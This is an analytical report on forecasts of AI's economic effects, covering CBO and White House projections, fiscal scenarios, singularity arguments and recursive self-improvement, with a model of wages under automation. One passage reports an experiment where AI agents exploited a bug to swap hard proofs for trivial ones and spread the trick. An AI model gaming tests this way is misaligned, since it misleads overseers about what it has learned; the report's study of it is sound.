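The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a non-partisan agency that prepares economic and budget projections for Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024), CBO left open whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending. Its February 2026 outlook assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). TFP is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain, and the sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that this leaves output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. CBO has not published a figure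 for AI's effect after that, although its long-term debt projection runs to 2056.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO expects faster productivity growth from AI to partly offset the slow growth of an ageing workforce.

The outlook also implies that the human role in the economy will hardly change. Labour force participation falls only from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, because of demographic change, and unemployment settles at 4.2% in 2032. If unemployment stayed at that rate, about 59% of people aged 16 and over would have a job in 2036. In the version of *Plan A* that Hamamoto consulted, the American employment rate is 17% in 2038.

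CBO's method makes a large departure from trend unlikely. CBO (2025) projects the economy's potential output with a model of the type that the economist Robert Solow developed, using the labour force, the services of the capital stock, and TFP. In its simplest form, the relation is:

*growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour*

Here α is the weight on capital, often about a third. AI enters as a small addition to the first term. Nothing in the equation makes TFP grow faster as AI improves, so it has no counterpart to the feedback loop in Good's argument. A forecaster can get explosive growth from the equation only by assuming explosive growth in its inputs. If capital grew as fast as output and the labour force grew by 0.4% a year, output growth of 15% would require TFP to grow by nearly 10% a year. CBO projects that TFP will grow by an average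 of 1.1% a year over the next 30 years.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that includes Britain and most EU members, has published somewhat higher figures. In its models, AI adds just over half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). That increase would still leave these economies growing at a familiar pace.

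### A more optimistic White House

The American government has more than one official growth projection. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0% a year over the 11-year budget window. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be about 12% larger than if it grew 1.8% a year. The difference between the two rates is twelve times the boost that CBO expects from AI, though AI may not account for all of it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses bolder language, predicting "a new wave of profound economic transformation". But 3.0% growth would not be unusual for the United States, and the economy would take over 23 years to double at that rate.

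According to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026), the expected benefits of AI are central to the administration's case for lower interest rates. The Irish Times column *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (August 2025) explains that the president's economic team expects AI and deregulation to reduce inflation and debt while raising growth. CBO agrees that AI will help growth but expects faster productivity growth to push interest rates up. When investment pays better, more people want to borrow. A government that counted on both faster growth and cheaper borrowing could therefore find its debt harder to carry than planned.

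### Four scenarios for the federal budget

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examined how larger effects from AI would change the federal budget. Their working paper is not an official projection, but Elmendorf once directed CBO, and the scenarios build on CBO's figures. CBO's baseline already includes an effect from AI, and the scenarios add to it. In that baseline, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years.

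| Scenario | Added TFP growth | Extra output after 30 years | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rising tide for everyone | 0.5 points a year | 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income | 136% of GDP |
| More inequality | 0.5 points a year | 16% | None | The top fifth of households | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points a year | 16% | 2% | The top fifth | 126% |
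| Capital wins | 1 point a year | 35% | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

A 2% fall means about 3 million people out of work at any given time, and on the same basis a 6% fall would mean about 10 million. In the third scenario, unemployment is one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be and labour force participation is one point lower. In the fourth, unemployment is two points higher and participation four points lower, with the changes spread over three decades. People who keep their jobs in that scenario get no extra pay from the economy growing by an extra third, though they get somewhat more from public services.

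Debt falls relative to the baseline in every scenario, mostly because public spending fails to keep up with the economy. This accounts for 30 of the 39 points in the first scenario. By law, pensions rise with prices rather than wages once people have retired, so retirees fall behind workers. Under CBO's methods, spending on defence, education and transport also lags behind GDP for part of the period. Higher revenue contributes only two points, and the other seven come from the effects of growth and interest rates on existing debt. Dynan and colleagues call the improvement at least partly illusory, because past Congresses have usually kept such spending roughly stable as a share of the economy. If future ones do the same, much of the improvement will disappear.

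The other debt figures depend on who receives the money. More inequality reduces the debt further because the top fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. Yet doubling the productivity boost in the last scenario produces no further reduction. There all the new income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues think the government would tax at only about 15%:

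1. They put the tax on ordinary new investment at roughly 10%.
2. They put the tax on existing assets and exceptional profits at 28%.
3. They assume that AI's returns divide equally between the two, which gives 19%, and subtract four points for evasion.

If the same income went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, the debt would fall by 94 percentage points instead of 49, to about 81% of GDP, which is below today's level. So a government could miss about half of the possible debt reduction from an AI boom because it taxes income from capital lightly.

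*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, reaches a similar conclusion over a shorter period. A once-in-a-generation jump in productivity could cut the annual deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but effects specific to AI might offset more than half of that reduction. Some of these effects would result from AI's success. For example, longer lives would mean more years of pensions, and an AI arms race would raise defence spending.

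Dynan and colleagues give no probabilities and say that assigning them would be exceedingly difficult. They also leave out some milder possibilities, such as AI having little effect or people choosing to work less because they earn more. Their most disruptive scenario adds one percentage point to annual growth and leaves most people employed after 30 years. That is severe by the standards of budget analysis but far less extreme than GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, in which growth returns to its post-war pace within about a year.

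### The Anthropic Institute's extreme case

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe much faster change in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, with Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic has an interest in persuading investors and customers that AI will transform the economy. A prediction of mass unemployment is less obviously good for its business, since it could lead to new taxes or restrictions. The paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's.

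The model works as follows:

1. The researchers choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people.
2. Firms give each piece of work to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper.
3. Some people in cognitive jobs, such as managers, professionals and office staff, lose their work and look for jobs elsewhere. Unemployment rises because the search takes time.
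4. The researchers compare the result with an economy without AI.

The projections cover three scenarios to 2030. Compared with a world without AI, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is growing by 15% a year, fast enough to double in about five years. Labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, a similar increase in output takes 30 years.

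In this extreme case, wages for physical jobs are 34% higher than they would be without AI, while wages for cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower. Moving from cognitive to physical work looks easier here than it would be, because Korinek and colleagues assume that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and that robots don't improve quickly enough to compete for the work. They end their projections at 2030 largely because they don't model rapid progress in robotics.

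Even this model can't produce a singularity. One restraint is that different kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another. With the value that Korinek and colleagues use, total output is

*Y = 1 / Σ(ωᵢ² / yᵢ)*

where *yᵢ* is the output of task *i* and *ωᵢ* is that task's share of spending. Suppose that each *yᵢ* initially equals *ωᵢ*, so that *Y* is 1. If AI made half of all tasks, measured by spending, infinitely plentiful and the rest stayed the same, total output would only double. If every displaced worker moved into the remaining tasks and doubled their output too, the total would be four times the original. The tasks that AI can't do still hold everything else back.

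The researchers also choose the pace of AI as an input to the model. In the model, AI helps produce new ideas, but physical work slows research, and the extra ideas don't make AI itself advance faster. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that omitting important feedback of this kind probably makes their estimated effects on innovation too low. The "extreme" label applies only within these limits.

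Like the budget economists, they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. But they asked 10,980 American adults when AI would manage various tasks, how widely people would use it and what would happen to displaced workers. When they fed the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial case. By this measure, the public expects AI to add about 8% to output by 2030, whereas CBO expects 1% by 2036. The 8% is derived from respondents' views about AI, and most of them have presumably never tried to estimate GDP and would not recognise the figure as their own forecast.

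### Why official numbers stay near the trend

CBO's mandate is to provide objective, impartial analysis, and CBO (2026) makes no recommendations. Its projections are meant to fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. Congress would surely change the law if millions of people lost their jobs, but CBO can't include guesses about future legislation in a baseline that Congress uses to judge legislation.

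Projections that aim for the middle outcome also barely reflect unlikely events. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the economy grows by 15% a year for the next decade and a 95% chance that it grows by 1.8% a year. The middle outcome is still 1.8% growth. But the probability-weighted average is an economy about 12% larger after ten years than 1.8% growth would produce, equivalent to steady growth of nearly 3% a year. An official who planned on that average would be wrong in either case, with a 95% chance of being too optimistic.

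History is another reason for caution. Wynne and Derr point out that American output per person kept to roughly the same trend through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the arrival of computers. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic Institute's extreme case, has also documented this long stability. Electrification and computers each looked at least as important at the time as AI does now. The trend already includes their effects, so a forecaster who expects AI to raise growth above it is assuming that AI will do more than replace the fading gains from older inventions. RAND adds that earlier transformative technologies took time to have their full effect.

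Official tests of the baseline also consider only small changes. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* considers four unfavourable ones, including slower productivity growth. Each would add between $142 billion and $324 billion, or at most about 1.6%, to the $20 trillion in deficits that CBO projected over ten years. Tests of this size are useful if the economy keeps working in much the same way, but officials can learn little from them about an economy in which most work no longer needs people.

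A wrong baseline is costly too. If Congress planned its spending around 3.0% growth and the economy grew by 1.8%, output would be about 11% smaller than planned after ten years. CBO expects federal revenue to be 17.8% of GDP in 2036. At that rate, revenue would fall short by about 2.2% of actual GDP, on top of the 6.7% deficit CBO already expects. The opposite mistake would bring in unexpected revenue, which is much easier to deal with.

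### Is the caution prudent?

Caution is probably justified for decisions about borrowing. Leading economists disagree so widely that a budget office could hardly defend any dramatic figure as the middle of the range. AI Frontiers contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Korinek, whose scenarios include annual growth of 18%. It calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate, and the difference between yearly rates is about 250-fold. A finance ministry that used a figure from the upper part of this range would be spending money that might never arrive, and would find it politically difficult to withdraw its promises.

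The economic data also give little reason yet to abandon the trend. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues still described AI's effects on the American labour market as relatively muted, although people were using AI much more. But they point out that the extreme scenario would look like the modest one at first, because almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027. If the extreme scenario is right, a budget office that waits for the data to change will therefore revise its projections late.

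The case against official caution is that a central estimate leaves out extreme outcomes and who earns the income. CBO does publish ranges, with roughly a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036. That leaves a one-in-three chance of growth outside the range, but the range doesn't distinguish 6% growth from 20%. It also covers only the size of the economy, not how income is distributed. Dynan and colleagues' last scenario has faster growth and lower debt than the baseline, which would look like good news in a budget report even though 6% of workers lose their place in the economy.

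Using the same cautious growth figure can be prudent when deciding how much to borrow but reckless when deciding what help to prepare for people who lose their jobs. A government that prepares for mass unemployment and doesn't get it has wasted some money on training and administration. But if it expects 4.2% unemployment and gets something like the extreme case, millions of people will be out of work with no system ready to support them.

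Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could act without changing the baseline. It could start small programmes now, or pass laws that trigger support automatically once unemployment stays above a set level or capital's share of income rises past a threshold. The players in RAND's economic games asked for much the same thing. Waiting would let officials target their policies more precisely, but when American factory jobs were lost to Chinese competition, much of the debate came only after the damage was deeply entrenched. Waiting is also risky if the gains from AI go mainly to a small group of owners, because by the time statistics confirm this, those owners may have enough political influence to block a response.

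## How plausible is a singularity?

A budget office that waits for economic data to change may learn of an AI boom too late to prepare for it, so officials have reason to ask beforehand how plausible a singularity is. The claim has four links, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Developers build AI about as capable as people.
2. This AI takes over AI research.
3. Improvement feeds on itself, so progress keeps accelerating.
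4. The result transforms the world outside computing.

If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a 41% chance. At 50% each, the figure is 6%. Because each probability assumes that the earlier links have held, an estimate of whether AI will take over AI research should assume that human-level AI already exists. This makes the takeover much more likely than it looks today, and ignoring it makes the estimate for the whole chain too low.

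Superintelligence would still be possible if the chain broke. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it: more computing power, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Only the last requires each improvement to help produce the next. Millions of human-level systems running much faster than people might outperform any ministry or drug company, even if no single system were cleverer than a person.

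### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument whose premises people can dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

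1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each of his premises also applies only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

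Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how developers build the AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to extend. Parents who get better at conceiving do not have cleverer babies, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the algorithm or training the system for longer. The AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

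The argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an infinite number of generations adds only about 21% in total.

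Chalmers suspects that the gains are more likely to grow than shrink. He points out that Alan Turing's ability was only fairly slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This example shows that talent matters, but not that the hundredth improvement is as easy to find as the first. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that the leading philosophical defences, including Chalmers's, don't provide that support.

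Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people or machines will choose not to keep building more intelligent AI. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not block such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. The same fear drives the race in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario.

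Genewein and colleagues list seven sources of friction on the way from AGI to superintelligence. The table adds an eighth from Chalmers and matches each to the link it mainly threatens.

| Objection | Link it mainly threatens | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Today's kind of neural network can't reach human level | Human-level AI | Developers keep extending the method, for example with better memory |
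| Good training data runs out | Human-level AI | AI can produce data through simulation, practice and search |
| AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | AI takes over research | Many systems together could still achieve more than people do |
| Research gets harder as a field matures | Improvement feeds on itself | A company can add AI researchers much faster than human ones |
| Nobody can test superhuman systems well or quickly enough | Improvement feeds on itself | AI can help to write and mark the tests |
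| Money, chips or energy run short | Improvement feeds on itself | AI earns revenue and makes computing more efficient |
| Governments or the public slow development down | All four | Economic and military competition pushes the other way |
| Skill at designing AI doesn't bring other skills with it | Transformation outside computing | A good designer could build other systems that have them |

Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these will merely slow progress and which could stop it.

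### How much AI research does AI do?

By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the work at the companies that build it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures. Two of its nine authors, including the lead author, work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

Each engineer at Anthropic added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with its researchers' decisions. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

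These numbers come from companies that profit when people believe in their products, and none of them directly measures scientific progress. More lines of code can mean longer programs. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and a 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

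The systems' abilities are uneven too. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. AI has clearly taken over many of the tasks in AI research, but the evidence doesn't show that it can do the whole job.

One reason it might never do so is that new concepts are hard to form. Genewein and colleagues think a present-day model trained on the usual amount of text, but only on science from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. If they are right, AI might speed up research within existing ideas and leave the breakthroughs to people. But this may matter less for AI research than for physics, because most gains in AI's efficiency have come from many small improvements rather than great discoveries.

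Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he puts the chance at over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. He calls this a reluctant conclusion because he isn't sure society is ready. Investors are also betting on self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The funding shows what investors hope for, but they can profit from bets with only a small chance of success.

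### The feedback condition

Even if AI did all AI research, progress might still slow down. Let *r* be the number of times that software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose also that AI does the research, and that doubling its quality doubles the amount of research it does per year. Then:

1. To double software quality, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
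2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the previous one.
3. Meanwhile, the AI has become twice as productive.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

Each doubling is faster than the one before if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. With *r* = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long, so an infinite number of doublings fits within about 3.4 times the length of the first. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

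| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Near the dividing line, a small difference in *r* changes the date of this improvement by years or decades, but it doesn't determine whether there is an explosion or stagnation. With an *r* of 0.8, progress slows down, but software would still improve a thousandfold within a generation.

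The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- A single number can describe software quality.
- Computing power stays fixed, and AI never has to wait for experiments.
- The value of *r* stays the same, however good the software becomes.
- Training and testing a new system take no time.

Most of these assumptions make the loop look faster than it would be. Assuming fixed computing power can make it look either faster or slower, since real companies keep buying chips. Their AI would have more computing power to run on, but might also need it for larger experiments.

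In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that AI can't reach infinite capability at a finite date unless the time needed for each round of self-improvement shrinks towards zero. Suppose that each new system doubles software quality but takes at least three months to train and test. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the fifth doubling takes three months, and later ones can't be any shorter. From then on, quality doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase.

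This would still be overwhelming for people trying to keep up. Ord adds that each system might also bring a larger improvement than the last, making growth faster than exponential but still never infinite. He doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. Whether the curve has a mathematical singularity hardly matters for governments, because the trouble begins well before that point.

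Ord also points out that such models usually describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which is like hiring more researchers of the same ability. Real systems could also become more intelligent, so in this respect the calculation may understate how fast progress could be.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They start from the historical value of *r*, which is about 1 because the efficiency of AI software and research effort (staff and experiments) have both roughly tripled each year. If AI did all the research, 1 would be the threshold above which progress keeps accelerating by itself.

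But people still do much of it, so doubling the efficiency of the software doesn't double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far it falls short:

1. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises a model by about 4.5 points.
2. With *r* at 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort. That requires roughly 15% more research for each point.
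3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all.
4. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each of the 16 points has added about 9%.

At 9% a point, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half. For the figure to reach 15%, AI would have had to make the staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research also depends on computing power, so the true figure may be well below 9%.

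But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to being used constantly. Recent points have probably added more than early ones, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result also depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has measured well. Published estimates of how much AI software's efficiency improves each year range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency improves tenfold while research effort triples, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be strong enough. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. OpenAI's huge increase in AI coding suggests that research effort is now growing faster than before, which would lower *r*. The estimate is therefore too rough to show that a self-sustaining acceleration is far away.

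### What could hold the loop back?

Computing power is the most obvious limit. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI produced ten times as many ideas, most would have to wait to be tested. Some better algorithms also reach their full benefit only in very large models, so companies may have to buy more chips before they can benefit from what their AI has discovered.

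AI may also improve some parts of the work and not others, which would limit the total gain much as it does in the Anthropic Institute's model of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that haven't improved limit it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that only part of a gain in AI's research ability may survive the process of developing and releasing the next system.

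Research gets harder as a field advances, but this is a weaker objection to a singularity if AI researchers can be copied. The chip industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s to keep chips improving at their historical pace. A company with AI researchers could run 18 times as many copies within hours by postponing other work, or within weeks by installing more machines. The copies would add only more thinking, and they would still have to wait for experiments, especially physical ones such as making a better chip.

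Testing could be a harder problem to solve, because a loop improves only what its tests reward. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. If developers had used those results to train the next system, they would have rewarded cheating. Flawed tests make a loop dangerous as well as slow, because people might not notice what the system has learned.

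Money could help the loop overcome some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Together they can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if better software alone can't. But the economic feedback takes longer because somebody has to earn the money and build the data centres, which would give governments more time to react.

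Governments and local communities can also stop that construction. Opponents helped get at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers considered this kind of obstacle the most likely, although people who object to a data centre near their homes may have no view about superintelligence.

### From better software to a different world

An intelligence explosion could occur inside computing and change much less outside it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a system might become ever better at programming without becoming better at solving social problems, fighting wars or making peace. In their economic model, Cunningham and colleagues likewise separate "broad" abilities, which raise economic output, from "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI and are all that the self-improvement loop needs.

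They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in software, games and much of mathematics. A computer can't so easily check whether a company should enter a new market or whether a peace plan will last. AI could therefore bring breakthroughs in mathematics and new materials while progress remains slow in fields where answers are harder to check.

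AI had not transformed ordinary firms by 2026. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. These answers are good evidence about the recent past but much weaker evidence about AI that doesn't exist yet.

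A narrow explosion might also become a broad one. A system that improves itself to score well on benchmarks could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it, and both abilities would be useful almost anywhere. Chalmers, answering his own objection, argues that a system that designs well doesn't need every other ability, because it could design systems that have them. But someone must be able to tell whether those systems work, which is hard in fields where progress is slow.

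Physical processes add delays that intelligence can't remove. Chemical reactions and biological growth take time, and scientists can't simulate all of them accurately. GO-Science allows for this in Take-Off, where new drugs still have to wait for clinical trials. Some dangers would arrive with little delay, however, because hacking is software work. Even a narrow explosion could threaten banks, power stations and governments long before it cured any disease.

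### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues summarise forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people make and update predictions, and from a large survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Cunningham and colleagues report a pilot study in which METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency.

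| Forecast | Event | Link it bears on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Human-level AI | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Transformation outside computing | Median 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI passes set tests for AGI | Human-level AI | About five years away |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, 2025 | AGI | Human-level AI | Medians from 2028 to 2035 |
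| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its successor without people | AI takes over research | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot study, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | Improvement feeds on itself | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |

None of these is a forecast of a singularity. Someone could accept both Clark's estimate and METR's. AI might be able to do research alone by 2028 and still not triple the pace of progress, because it would have to wait for chips and experiments. Progress could also speed up for reasons other than the loop, such as a surge of investment.

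The two dates from the survey are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires not only that somebody can build the machines but also that employers use them. That could take decades, but 69 years is a long time for employers to ignore machines that do every task better than their staff. The researchers surveyed probably also answered differently because one question made them think about tasks and the other about whole occupations. Even with the same definition, different wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

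Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether current methods can reach human level, how fast AI would then improve, and how quickly the rest of the economy would follow.

Forecasts also depend on when they are made. In the survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Metaculus forecasts of AGI have gone from about 50 years away to about five. Individuals can change their minds even faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his opinion two months later. 80,000 Hours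 also lists evidence on both sides, including AI companies' rapidly growing revenue and AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

Most methods now give earlier dates than they used to, and Sarma and colleagues treat this consistency as a stronger signal than any single forecast. The methods are not fully independent, though, because survey respondents and Metaculus users follow the same news. AGI forecasters also have no record of success, since AGI hasn't arrived yet. Earlier enthusiasts did badly. Yudkowsky, for example, predicted in 1996 a singularity by 2021, though he later abandoned the estimate. Chalmers was more cautious and said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

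A planner could reasonably treat self-sustaining acceleration before 2030 as unlikely but far from negligible. METR's forecasters took much the same view of a threefold acceleration in 2025, before most of the evidence that AI was doing substantial AI research had appeared. Planning for human-level AI only in the 2040s would mean ignoring most forecasts made since 2025.

### Why detailed pictures are less plausible

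Even someone who expects a singularity should doubt most descriptions of life after it. A detailed picture can never be more probable than the event it depends on, and, as with policy scenarios, added details usually make it less so. Suppose someone thinks the following:

- A singularity has a 40% chance of happening this century.
- If it happens, there is a 50% chance that the machines protect people.
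- If they do, there is a 30% chance that governments share the wealth equally.
- If governments do so, there is a 50% chance that people still decide policy.

A world with all four features then has a 3% chance. This person could think, without contradiction, that a singularity is a serious possibility and that *Plan A*'s future is improbable.

Some details lower a scenario's probability more than others. If machines can do every job for less than a person needs to live on, then most people almost certainly can't live on wages, so adding that detail hardly lowers the probability. Adding an auction of galaxies lowers it more, because nothing else in the scenario implies one.

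A singularity could still be likely even if every specific prediction of life after it is unlikely. Suppose life after a singularity could turn out in a thousand different ways, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The chance of a singularity would then be 50%. A critic who finds Tegmark's robotic children ridiculous has a good reason to doubt that future, but no reason to doubt that AI could automate AI research. To dispute the singularity, the critic has to dispute one of the four links.

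None of those links determines what goals the machines would have or who would control them. The feedback calculation gives the same result whether the self-improving AI is helpful, hostile or indifferent. With better estimates of *r*, people could judge how much time they have to prepare, but not whether they would end up as Bostrom's people of leisure or in one of CFG's enclaves.

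## What would people live on, and what would they still decide?

Life after a singularity would depend on where people's income comes from and which decisions they still make. They could keep their income and lose their influence over decisions, or the reverse. Economists can say a good deal about income, because wages depend on what machines can do and what they cost. Influence is harder to define, and nobody has measured it well.

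### When wages rise and when they collapse

Suppose a machine checks 20 insurance claims an hour and costs £4 an hour to run, or 20p a claim. An employer who can use the machine won't pay anyone more than that, so a person who checks five claims an hour can earn at most £1 an hour from this task. If the running cost then falls fourfold in a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues describe, that maximum drops to 25p an hour.

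The ceiling on wages applies only to checking claims. Claims clerks can move to work that machines can't do, such as inspecting a flooded house, and that work may pay better than before because cheaper checking lets insurers handle more claims. Wages in general depend on how much work is left that machines can't do.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the whole process. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines can do more of these tasks. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker, and firms use whichever is cheaper. As in the Anthropic Institute's model, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so firms will pay well for those that only people can do.

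One of their examples has ten units of capital for each worker. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, output per worker *Y* and the wage *w* are

*Y = [Φ⁵/10⁴ + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4)* and *w = Y⁵(1 − Φ)⁵*

as long as Φ is no higher than 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond that, both stay constant.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Output per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
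| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1 | 11 | 9% |

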